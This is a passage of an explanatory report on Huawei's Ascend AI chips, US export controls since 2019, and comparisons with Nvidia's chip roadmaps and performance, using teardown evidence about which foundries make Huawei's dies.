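# Huawei's AI chips, the US lead in AI hardware, and how long export controls can last

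## How Huawei lost and rebuilt its chip business, and what "closing the gap" can mean

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese company based in Shenzhen that makes telecommunications equipment, smartphones and computer chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designs the chips, including the Kirin line for phones and the Ascend line for artificial intelligence. An AI chip performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, and these operations make up most of the computation in training an AI model and in running it for users (inference). The American company Nvidia dominates the world market for AI chips, and Huawei is the leading designer in China. Since 2019 the United States has used export controls, which require a government license to supply certain goods or technologies to certain buyers, to keep the most advanced chips and the means of making them first from Huawei and then from all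 of China. Huawei's progress under these controls is therefore the main test of how long they can protect the American lead.

### From the Entity List to the Mate 60 Pro

On May 16, 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates, including HiSilicon, on the Entity List, a register of companies that the government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The BIS notice, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites a 13-count indictment of Huawei that included violations of American sanctions on Iran. Anyone supplying Huawei with goods covered by American export law now needed a license, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial. *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, traces the decision to a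 broader fear that cheap, good Huawei equipment would become the backbone of the world's 5G phone networks.

The listing left a large loophole. It covered American goods and foreign goods with enough controlled American content, but not necessarily chips that a Taiwanese factory made to a Huawei design. Huawei kept designing chips with American software and ordering them from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other companies' designs). According to Caixin Global (2020), Huawei was TSMC's second-largest client and used its chips in high-end phones, base stations and servers. In *Commerce Addresses Huawei’s Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the press release announcing the remedy, U.S. Department of Commerce officials complained that these orders defeated the purpose of the listing because the foundries used American equipment.

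That dependence on equipment let Washington restrict Huawei's chip supply. Under an older provision, the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad can fall under American export law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software. BIS wrote a special version for Huawei, effective May 15, 2020. The Federal Register (2020), the government's official journal, sets out two tests for a chip. The foundry must use essential equipment that is itself a product of specified American technology or software, and the chip's design must come from Huawei or one of its listed affiliates. If the chip meets both tests and the seller knows it is going to Huawei, the seller needs an American license, even if the chip never enters the United States. Foundries could still deliver chips already in production on May 15 if they shipped them before September 14.

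Huawei could still have bought chips designed by other companies, but BIS closed that route too on August 17, 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020) summarizes the wider rule, which applied whenever a listed Huawei company was a buyer, intermediary or user of a chip, no matter who had designed it. The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), also added 38 affiliates to the 114 already listed and ended most of a temporary license that had let some business with Huawei continue since 2019.

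The effect was quick. In August, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, announced that production of high-end Kirin chips would stop on September 15 and that the current generation might be the last (Fortune, 2020). By October, TSMC expected to sell Huawei nothing in the fourth quarter.

Huawei's AI chips came from the same factories as its phone chips, though the phone business got more attention. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, gives the fullest account in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Huawei had planned to make a 7 nm AI chip at TSMC in 2020. (Labels such as 7 nm refer to generations of manufacturing, called process nodes; lower numbers mean more densely packed transistors.) The timing was good for Huawei because the Chinese Communist Party had ordered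 government agencies and many state-owned companies to drop foreign technology within three years. After the cut-off, Huawei could not meet that demand, and Nvidia got the sales.

Three years later, at the end of August 2023, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro. It advertised the phone's satellite calls but not its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes how electronics are made, took the phone apart and found a new chip, the Kirin 9000s, made by Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's most advanced foundry. Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023) reported the finding on September 5. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow Analysis* identified the process as SMIC's second-generation 7 nm node and noted that SMIC had not used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography.

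Lithography prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints the finest features. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and none has ever gone to China, so SMIC has to use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. To make equally fine features with DUV, it must print a single layer as several separate patterns, which takes longer and creates more chances for error.

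Brookings concludes from the Mate 60 Pro that Huawei had recovered, with products "fully competitive" with American ones. That may be fair for the phone as a whole, but its 2023 chip was made at an older node than the one Huawei had lost access to. Yole Group, a market research firm that also took the phone apart, compared the chip with Huawei's 2020 flagship chip, the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made at 5 nm.

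The chip also wasn't wholly Chinese. SMIC's 7 nm line depended on foreign tools and, according to CSIS, had been running since July 2021, more than a year before the first general American controls on chipmaking equipment. The phone showed that SMIC could make a fairly advanced chip for a commercial product with foreign machines, but not whether it could keep expanding once those machines became harder to buy.

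The break with TSMC was also incomplete. In October 2024, TechInsights found an advanced TSMC processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024). Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule. Government officials and industry sources told CSIS that shell companies had placed the orders on Huawei's behalf.

### How an AI chip is made

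The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon or the finished package, which in a modern AI chip holds many such pieces. Making a packaged AI chip takes four steps, usually split among several companies.

The first step is design. Engineers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have and how data will reach them, then use specialized software to turn the plan into a circuit layout. Huawei has the least catching up to do in this step. CSIS judges that the company's AI chip design has been strong since before the controls.

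A foundry then prints the layout in layers onto a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. The logic die, which does the computing, cannot exceed about 850 square millimeters. AI chips often come close to that limit, while a phone processor is a fraction of the size. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect because manufacturing defects fall more or less at random across the wafer. If D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die, the yield, or share of dies with no defect, is roughly e^(−DA), so it drops exponentially as dies grow.

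Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of a 137 mm² Kirin phone chip. If 70 percent of these dies are good, the yield of an 800 mm² die at the same defect density would be 0.70^(800/137), or about 12 percent. A production line that is good enough for phone chips could therefore spoil seven out of eight large AI dies. The actual loss is smaller because designers can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest as a slower chip. Still, the lower yield of large dies is the main reason the Mate 60 Pro showed less about Huawei's ability to make AI chips than about its ability to make phone chips.

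The third step is memory. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are stored in memory, and the chip has to read them repeatedly as it generates text. If the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary memory dies stacked beside the logic die and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Stacking the dies is difficult, and few companies can do it well.

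Packaging joins the logic dies and HBM stacks by mounting them on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon that contains only dense copper wiring, and enclosing the assembly in one housing. Larger packages allow more computing power per chip, but they also make failure expensive, since one bad joint can ruin several good dies and all the memory next to them.

| Step | What comes out | For Nvidia | For Huawei |
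|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Circuit layout | Nvidia | Huawei, through HiSilicon |
| Fabrication | Logic die | TSMC | SMIC; some dies from TSMC |
| Memory | HBM stacks | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT and XMC; older stocks of foreign HBM |
| Packaging | Finished chip | TSMC | Outside partners in China |

The last cell of the table is vague because the public record is vague. China has large, experienced packaging companies, such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian, but Epoch AI cites them only as evidence of China's general strength in packaging and doesn't identify any of them as the Ascend's packager. CXMT and XMC, the two Chinese memory makers, are only starting to produce HBM in quantity.

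American controls now cover four parts of this chain: finished chips, foundry services, HBM and chipmaking equipment. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted sales to all of China of finished AI chips above certain performance thresholds and of equipment for making advanced chips. (Brookings misdates this rule to September 2022.) In October 2023 it tightened both sets of restrictions and changed the chip thresholds to cover the models Nvidia had adapted for Chinese customers. The 2020 rule had already cut Huawei off from foundry services, and the 2022 and 2023 packages were supposed to do the same to China's other designers of advanced AI chips. In December 2024 BIS added controls on HBM and further limits on equipment. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes the aim as denying China high-end chips, the tools to make its own chips, and the components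 to build its own tools.

### Measuring computing power

Chipmakers state speed in operations per second, but the figure depends on how long the numbers are. A chip usually gets through twice as many 4-bit operations (FP4) as 8-bit ones (FP8) in the same time, so a company can double its headline figure by quoting the shorter format. American export rules correct for this with total processing performance (TPP): trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. For Huawei's current Ascend 950, with the speeds that Epoch AI lists, the two formats give the same score:

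2,000 × 4 = 8,000 in FP4, and 1,000 × 8 = 8,000 in FP8.

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs 1,979 trillion FP8 operations per second and so has a TPP of about 15,800.

For adding up the output of whole companies, analysts prefer the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any amount of computing power as a number of H100 chips. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by that of the H100, or compares the two in FP16 where a chip has no FP8 mode. For one Ascend 950:

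1,000 ÷ 1,979 ≈ 0.51 H100e.

A million Ascend 950s therefore count as roughly half a million H100s. Both measures cover only theoretical arithmetic speed. They leave out memory speed, the links between chips and the software, so they can overstate or understate real performance. The version of the 950 with faster memory roughly matches the H100 in memory bandwidth, so it should do better than 0.51 suggests on work limited mainly by memory bandwidth. But Huawei's programming software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which lowers the real figure.

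### Five gaps

People who argue about whether Huawei is closing the gap with Nvidia often mean different gaps. There are at least five, and Huawei could close some while others grow.

The most familiar meaning of "closing the gap" is parity per chip, where one Ascend does as much as one Nvidia chip of the same year. Even by this standard, whether Huawei is keeping up depends on whether the gap is measured in years or as a ratio of operations per second. Epoch AI expects Huawei to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030, but it expects the ratio between the two companies' best chips to widen because Nvidia's next generations improve so steeply.

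Matching Nvidia per system is easier than matching it per chip. Both companies' customers train large models on machines in which many chips share very fast links, and Huawei can put more chips into each machine. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 chips. With B300 chips, each rated at 13,500 trillion FP4 operations per second, a rack has the same theoretical FP4 throughput as 486 Ascend 950s, and Huawei plans systems of 8,192. Using more chips takes more electricity and optical cable, adds parts that can fail, and requires software that keeps distant chips from waiting on one another.

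Those big systems don't narrow the third gap, the total computing power that each company produces, because every chip in them comes out of the same limited supply. A company can match its rival's best machine and still be able to build only a few of them. Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply that Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and that its average chip will have about 15 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's total at a little under 4 percent of Nvidia's.

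This third measure comes closest to what most American policymakers worry about, though it compares two companies rather than two countries. China has other chip designers, such as Cambricon, and Google makes its own AI chips. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that they have bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad.

Replacing Nvidia inside China requires none of the first three. Beijing can do it by telling companies what not to buy, and Brookings argues that it has. By mid-May 2026, Chinese companies had not bought any of the Nvidia H200 chips that Washington had cleared for sale, because their own government objected. On this reading, Chinese officials are accepting weaker AI models now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later. Replacing Nvidia this way hurts its business and may well speed up Huawei's learning, but it is poor evidence that Huawei's chips are as good, because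 buyers are not free to choose Nvidia's. Nvidia's sales inside China can also fall to nothing while Chinese companies keep using its chips in data centers in Singapore or Malaysia, though Brookings considers this practice marginal in scale.

The fifth gap is in AI models. China might need only enough computing power to train and run models close to the best in the world, however much more the Americans have. This idea became more convincing in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that CSIS rates as broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run for the underlying model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, an unusually low figure. The run used H800s, versions of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with the first American rules.

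But counting only the final training run leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments and all the computing needed to serve users. The amount of computing needed to compete also keeps rising. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories with far more chips could apply the same savings and go further. In a July 2024 interview, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, named the bans on advanced chips, not money, as the company's difficulty.

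Brookings disputes that the frontier is the right target. If the benefit of AI comes from using decent models across factories, offices and laboratories, then being some months behind matters little, and China's cheap open models and ample electricity matter more. This argument has some merit, but widespread use also requires a lot of computing power. Barclays, in a forecast that CSIS cites, expected inference to make up 70 percent of computing demand by 2026. China's shortage of chips would therefore remain a problem, and its total chip output would still matter.

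### What "durable" controls would be

Calling the controls "durable" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the rules stay on the books and the government enforces them. Controls can fail in this sense if Washington loosens the rules, as it has in part since 2025, or if smugglers and shell companies evade them. "Durable" can also mean that the controls keep holding Huawei back. Even a fully enforced rule can have little effect if the company it targets no longer needs what it forbids. According to the second CSIS paper, controls matter only while the United States and its allies have technology that China wants and needs.

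Allen's two requirements for success correspond to these senses. The United States must prevent large-scale smuggling of AI chips, and it must prevent Huawei and SMIC from offering a workable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. He thinks both are "exceedingly difficult" and expects controls to slow China at best. Smuggling is harder to prevent for chips, which are made by the million and fit in a suitcase, than for chipmaking machines, which are heavy, few in number, and need skilled people to install and maintain them.

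Distinguishing these senses changes how one reads the evidence. The TSMC dies in Huawei's AI chips show that enforcement failed. They also suggest that the restriction still hurt, because a company with enough good dies from SMIC would have had little reason to order through shell companies in Taiwan. By contrast, the 2020 rule was still in force when the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, yet Huawei had found a way back into high-end phones after about three years, with a chip one node older.

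The second sense also depends on how Huawei would have done without the controls, which nobody can observe. Allen believes that in 2020 Huawei was about to become a serious challenger to Nvidia in China, helped by TSMC's factories and state pressure on buyers, so even impressive progress since then may fall short of where it was heading. The second CSIS paper stresses an opposite effect, which is that the controls pushed Beijing into an all-out effort to do without foreign suppliers. Without the controls, Huawei would probably have better chips today, but it would have had less reason to buy from SMIC and CXMT.

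## What Huawei's and Nvidia's published chip plans show

Huawei and Nvidia both announce AI chips years before they sell them. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, laid out the company's plans through 2028. Huawei followed on September 18, 2025, at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. Eric Xu (2025), one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave dates and speeds for Ascend chips up to the 970 in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*. He promised a new generation every year, each with twice the computing power of the one before. On September 17, 2026, another rotating chairman, David Wang, moved some of those dates earlier.

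The table compares the two companies' chips. Speeds are in PFLOPS (1 PFLOPS is 1,000 trillion operations per second), and bandwidth is how fast a chip reads its own memory. Most of Huawei's memory figures come from *Huawei Connect 2025*, a summary of the conference by the research firm Forrester. Those for the 910C come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. The Rubin Ultra figures are Epoch AI's median estimates.

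| Chip | Date | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Huawei** | | | | | |
| 910C | 2025 | No FP8 mode (0.8 in FP16) | No FP4 mode | 128 | 3.2 |
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 | 4 | 288 | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | No figure | 8 | No figure | No figure |
| 970 (2025 figures) | 2028 | 4 | 8 | 288 | 14.4 |
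| 980 | 2029 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| **Nvidia** | | | | | |
| H100 | 2022 | 2 | No FP4 mode | 80 | 3.35 |
| B300 | 2025 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |
| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 22 |
| Rubin Ultra | 2028 | No figure | About 38 | About 256 | About 31 |
| Feynman | 2028 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No figure |

### How the roadmap changed in a year

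Huawei makes the 950 in two versions because a language model does two kinds of work when it answers a user. In the prefill stage, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed determines how long this takes. In the decode stage, it produces the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It must read the model's parameters from memory again for each token, so memory bandwidth matters more. Huawei built the 950PR for prefill and for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, and the 950DT for decode and training. Both use the same logic dies, but the DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth.

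In 2025 Xu listed a single 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027, without separate dates for a DT and a PR version (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Wang has now set the 960DT for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than Xu's date, and the 960PR for the third, one quarter earlier. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) gives the same dates. The 970 is still due in 2028, and Wang added the 980 for 2029. If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 950DT will be its best training chip for about three months.

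One of the chips, the 960PR, may also have become faster. Anton Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reported that its FP4 performance was double what people had expected. In its written account of the speech, reproduced in Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei wrote that the 960's performance had doubled, but it gave no FP4 figure for the 960PR and may have meant only the planned improvement over the 950.

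The figure comes from the stage. 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*, reported from the conference that Wang gave the 960DT 2 PFLOPS in FP8 and 4 in FP4, exactly as Xu had planned, and the 960PR 8 PFLOPS in FP4. Shilov's report therefore holds for FP4. Nothing in Huawei's text points to a similar gain in FP8. It describes a system of 4,096 Ascend 960s with a total of 8,000 PFLOPS in FP8, and

8,000 ÷ 4,096 ≈ 1.95 PFLOPS per chip,

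which is the 2025 target.

Somala and Bye (2026) summarize Epoch AI's research in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, which takes the new roadmap into account. They interpret the change as a redesign for short number formats, which gets more operations out of the same amount of silicon. They put the planned gain at sevenfold over two generations. The 2025 figures implied a fourfold gain, from 2 PFLOPS in FP4 for the 950 to 8 for the 970. Huawei will presumably raise its FP4 target for the 970, since the 960PR is now supposed to reach the old target a year earlier.

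Customers may not get the chips a full three quarters sooner, because Xu's dates were for when chips would be "available" and the new ones are for when they will be "ready" (就绪). According to 李, air-cooled systems with the 960 will go on sale in the second quarter of 2027 and liquid-cooled ones in the third; 董 gives the third and fourth quarters. Xu had promised a 960 system for the fourth quarter, so the first systems would come two quarters early by 李's dates and one by 董's. They would also be smaller, with up to 4,096 chips instead of 15,488.

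### Why the 2026 chip scores below its predecessor

On total processing performance (TPP), the speed-times-bit-length score in American export rules, the 950 is a step back:

910C: 800 × 16 = 12,800

950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000

H100: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000

The 950 scores 37.5 percent less than the 910C, and its two logic dies are about 40 percent smaller, so the smaller area could explain almost the whole drop. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies to get a better yield from SMIC, after reportedly relying on TSMC for many of the 910C's dies. Xu told the conference that every new chip would double its predecessor's memory bandwidth, but the 950PR has half as much as the 910C, and the 950DT has only a quarter more than the 910C.

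TPP leaves out most of what Huawei added in the 950. The 910C has no FP8 or FP4 mode, so it runs a model in either format no faster than in FP16. The 950 is a quarter faster than the 910C in FP8 (1,000 trillion operations per second against 800 trillion) and two and a half times as fast in FP4. It is slower only in FP16, where it reaches at most about 550 trillion.

Shorter numbers also take up less memory. In an example from the market research firm TrendForce, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB in a 16-bit format, which is more than one 910C holds, but 35 GB in FP4. Shorter formats are less precise, however, since 4 bits can represent only 16 different values. Huawei has designed its own formats, HiF8 for the 950 and HiF4 for the 960, to limit this loss of precision. Xu claimed that HiF8 comes close to the precision of FP16 and that HiF4 is more precise than other companies'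 4-bit formats.

The 950 should also be easier to program. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction works on a long row of numbers. This is efficient when the programmer has arranged the data in neat blocks but awkward when the data are scattered. Nvidia's CUDA uses SIMT (single instruction, multiple threads), in which the programmer writes the steps for one small piece of data and the chip runs them on thousands of pieces in parallel. The 950 supports both. It can also fetch data from memory in pieces of 128 bytes, where its predecessor fetched at least 512, so a program that needs only 128 bytes from one place no longer wastes three quarters of each read. CUDA programs must still be adapted to run on an Ascend, but these changes remove one reason that was so hard.

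The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published Chris McGuire's analysis *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025. Based on the lower score, McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced AI chips in China, and that TSMC may have made most or even all of the 910Cs and their predecessors, the 910Bs. The smaller dies fit well with Huawei having trouble making chips in China, but the specifications are weaker evidence that TSMC made the earlier chips, because poor yields at SMIC would explain the new design just as well as no production there at all.

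McGuire also calls the 950 worse than the 910C, which is true of its TPP but not of its speed in FP8 or FP4. He acknowledges that TPP doesn't capture the benefits of these formats and argues that counting them would make the American lead look even larger. That was a fair point about the 910C, which supports neither format, but it doesn't apply to the 950.

### Nvidia's lead depends on the measure

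The B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 in FP4, the comparison people quote most often. The ratio is smaller on other measures. The 950DT is the fairer comparison for the B300 because the 950PR has much slower memory.

| Measure | B300 | Ascend 950DT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 speed | 13.5 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 6.75 |
| FP8 speed | 4.5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 4.5 |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 2 |
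| FP4 operations per second per dollar | 0.34 trillion | 0.10 trillion | 3.4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | 1 |

The ratio is larger in FP4 than in FP8 because the B300 triples its speed going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, while the 950 only doubles it. A lab that works in FP8 therefore loses less speed by using Ascends than the FP4 ratio suggests.

The last two rows depend on uncertain prices. Epoch AI assumes about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT, which has no official price. The limited evidence available is consistent with the 950DT estimate. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* cites a price of 111,000 yuan, or about $16,000, for the first card with a 950PR, but warns that AI chips have no real street price. That card performs 1,560 trillion FP4 operations per second, so it provides about 0.10 trillion per dollar (1,560 ÷ 16,000),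 roughly the same as the 950DT.

On these assumptions, a customer who mainly needs bandwidth, as in decode, gets as much bandwidth per dollar from Huawei as from Nvidia. But the customer has to buy, house and power twice as many chips, and Huawei's weaker software will waste more of the chips' capacity.

### The forecasts of a seventeenfold gap

McGuire estimated that the best American chips had about five times the TPP of the best Chinese ones in late 2025, and expected the ratio to reach 17 by the second half of 2027. Epoch AI's full report gives a similar ratio for 2027, 17.5, which is also the ratio between the FP4 performance of Nvidia's Rubin (35 PFLOPS) and Huawei's 950 (2 PFLOPS).

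Part of the increase comes from Huawei's move to a smaller chip. Rubin's TPP is 35,000 × 4 = 140,000. If Huawei had kept selling chips as powerful as the 910C, the ratio would be 140,000 ÷ 12,800, or about 11, instead of 17.5.

Both forecasts also predate the September 2026 roadmap, which changes the result considerably. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter of 2027, it will be about a ninth as fast as Rubin in both FP4 and FP8. Rubin's FP4 lead over the 960PR, due in the third quarter, would be about 4.4 times (35 ÷ 8), smaller than the B300's lead over the 950 today. The 4.4 figure needs some caution because it covers only one number format and a line of chips that Huawei designs for prefill and recommendation, not training.

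McGuire also expected Huawei to have nothing better than Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, until the fourth quarter of 2027. The 960DT would now pass the H200 in the first quarter of that year, though its TPP would be only slightly higher (16,000 against 15,800).

For 2028, Epoch AI expects Rubin Ultra to be one to two times as fast as Rubin in FP4, and its report estimated that Rubin Ultra would be 9 to 18 times as fast as the Ascend 960. The same assumptions give roughly 4 to 9 times with the 960PR's new speed.

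### How a steady lag can produce a growing ratio

The gap in years is the time between Huawei's newest chip and the first Nvidia chip that was as good. Epoch AI compares the 950 with the H100 of 2022 and gets four years. This is about right for the 950DT's bandwidth but understates the gap in arithmetic, where the 950 reaches only half the H100's speed. For later chips, Epoch's full report gives a lag of three to four years through 2030. Somala and Bye, writing a week after Wang's speech, estimated around four years.

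Such a lag can stay the same while the ratio between the two companies' chips grows. Let P(t) be the performance of the leader's best chip in year t. A follower who is L years behind sells a chip with performance P(t − L), so the ratio between them is

P(t) ÷ P(t − L).

This ratio is the factor by which the leader has improved in the last L years. If the leader improves by the same factor g every year, the ratio is always g^L. If the leader starts improving faster, the ratio rises even though the follower is still L years behind.

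Nvidia's chips are improving faster than before, so a four-year lag means a larger performance gap. In mid-2024, Nvidia's best chips had a TPP of about 15,800, or 3.2 times the roughly 5,000 of the A100, its best chip four years earlier. In late 2026, a company four years behind would be selling the equivalent of an H100, with a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's Rubin, at 140,000, would have almost 9 times as much.

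If Huawei doubles computing power every year, as it has promised, it would stay about four years behind Nvidia. The 970's original target was 8 PFLOPS in FP4. Doubling that would bring the 980 to 16 PFLOPS in 2029, slightly more than Nvidia's B300 had in 2025. Doubling again would bring Huawei to 32 PFLOPS in 2030, close to the 35 PFLOPS of Nvidia's Rubin in 2026.

The new roadmap shortens Huawei's lag behind Nvidia, especially in FP4. In FP8, the 960DT will match the H100 in early 2027, a little over four years after Nvidia began shipping it. Under the 2025 plan, Huawei would have taken about five years. In FP4, the 960PR should reach 8 PFLOPS in the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI had expected Huawei to reach that level with the 970 in late 2028, and considered that chip close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. The FP4 lag therefore falls from four years to a little under three. Huawei doesn't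 claim that its individual chips will catch up with Nvidia's. Xu told the 2025 conference that mainland China would remain behind in manufacturing "for a relatively long time", and he presented larger systems as the answer.

### Where plans and products differ

Huawei's record on this roadmap is short and so far mixed. The 950PR went into mass production in the first quarter of 2026, as Xu had promised. But the first card to use it, the Atlas 350, offers 1.56 PFLOPS in FP4 and up to 112 GB of memory, compared with the planned 2 PFLOPS and 128 GB. Huawei sells the 950 in several grades, which differ in how many cores are switched on. The fastest 950PR reaches about 1.8 PFLOPS, and only the top grade of the 950DT reaches 2. The B300 is 8.7 times as fast as the Atlas 350 in FP4, rather than the 6.75 times implied by Huawei's plan.

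A launch date is also a poor guide to how many chips customers can buy. McGuire assumed that a chip released in the fourth quarter of 2027 would not be widely available until 2028. In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, Peddie (2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the September conference that it could not meet demand. Peddie also notes that some of the numbers Huawei announced still lack a datasheet.

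Performance in use can fall well short of the specifications. The 910C has 81 percent of the H100's TPP, but DeepSeek researchers cited by McGuire found that it delivered only 60 percent of the H100's performance.

Nvidia's plans are no firmer. When Xu spoke in 2025, Nvidia planned to launch its largest Rubin Ultra system in 2027, but recent reports put the denser Rubin Ultra racks in 2028. According to early reports, the chip would have 1 TB of memory, but Nvidia is now considering versions with as little as 192 GB because memory is scarce and expensive. Feynman, the generation after Rubin, is also due in 2028. If Nvidia delays it, the ratio for that year will shrink even if Huawei makes no progress.

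## What teardowns and factory data show about how the chips are made

Huawei's published plans give the speed of each Ascend chip but not who makes its parts. This matters for judging export controls, because a chip designed in China but made in Taiwan and South Korea is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can do. The best evidence comes from laboratories that buy the chips, cut them open and measure what is inside.

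### How a teardown identifies the manufacturer

Memory is usually the easier part to trace, because memory makers mark their dies. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis*, for example, identifies the exact SK Hynix part in an Nvidia chip's HBM stacks. If a marking leaves doubt, die size helps. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, took apart the Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone processor of late 2025, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They X-rayed one memory package, calculated the number of bits per square millimeter, and found that the figure matched a known CXMT process.

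A logic die takes more work to trace to a foundry because its markings normally give only the designer. Analysts slice through the die, photograph the cross-section with an electron microscope, and measure the pitch (the distance from one feature to the next) of the transistors and of each layer of wiring. A foundry uses the same minimum pitches for every chip it makes on a given node, so together they identify the node. Before anyone had measured the Kirin 9030, observers disagreed about whether its process was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved version of SMIC's older N+2. According to TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, the measurements showed that it was N+3, a new SMIC node.

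A photograph of the circuit layout is much weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* compared photographs of the original Ascend 910, which TSMC made, and the later 910B. The photographs showed that the 910B had fewer cores, but the article could say only that SMIC "allegedly" made it. SemiAnalysis, which TechPowerUp quotes, concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of 910Bs.

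Even a careful teardown covers only the units examined. Ahmad and Wagner bought several 16 GB versions of the same Huawei phone and found Samsung memory in some and CXMT memory in others.

### TSMC's dies in the 910C

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had obtained a 910C and finished its first analyses. In October it reported that several samples contained logic dies made by TSMC and HBM2E, an older generation of memory, made by Samsung and SK Hynix. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) limited this finding to "at least some" of the chips.

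Huawei got the TSMC dies through a company called Sophgo, which placed the orders in its own name. Epoch AI describes Sophgo as a shell company and estimates that Huawei bought about $500 million worth of 7 nm wafers through it in 2024. McGuire puts the total for 2023 and 2024 at nearly three million Ascend dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), another SemiAnalysis report, gives a figure of more than 2.9 million.

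That is enough to account for every Ascend that Huawei sold in two years. Patel and colleagues estimate shipments of 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B has one logic die and a 910C has two. If all the other chips had one die, Huawei needed

507,000 + 152,000 + (2 × 653,000) ≈ 2.0 million dies.

Epoch AI assumes that packaging ruins a fifth of the chips. That would raise the number needed to about 2.5 million, which the TSMC stock would still have covered.

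This doesn't prove that SMIC made none of them. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but they expected many of those dies to sit unused for lack of HBM. The shipment figures fit both that account and McGuire's suggestion that TSMC made nearly everything equally well. Either way, the growth in Ascend sales in 2024 and 2025 reflects Huawei's stockpile of foreign parts and doesn't measure Chinese manufacturing.

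Huawei may still be getting other chips from TSMC. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei has again used shell companies to have TSMC make its data center CPU, on a 5 nm process, and the switches that connect Ascend chips. If so, SMIC has more capacity left for AI chips. There is no published teardown of the switches like the one of the 910C.

### Fine features without EUV

Once the TSMC dies run out, Huawei depends on SMIC, which relies on DUV lithography. A single DUV exposure can print lines as close as roughly 80 nm apart, but the transistors in the Kirin 9030 have fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) about 32 nm apart.

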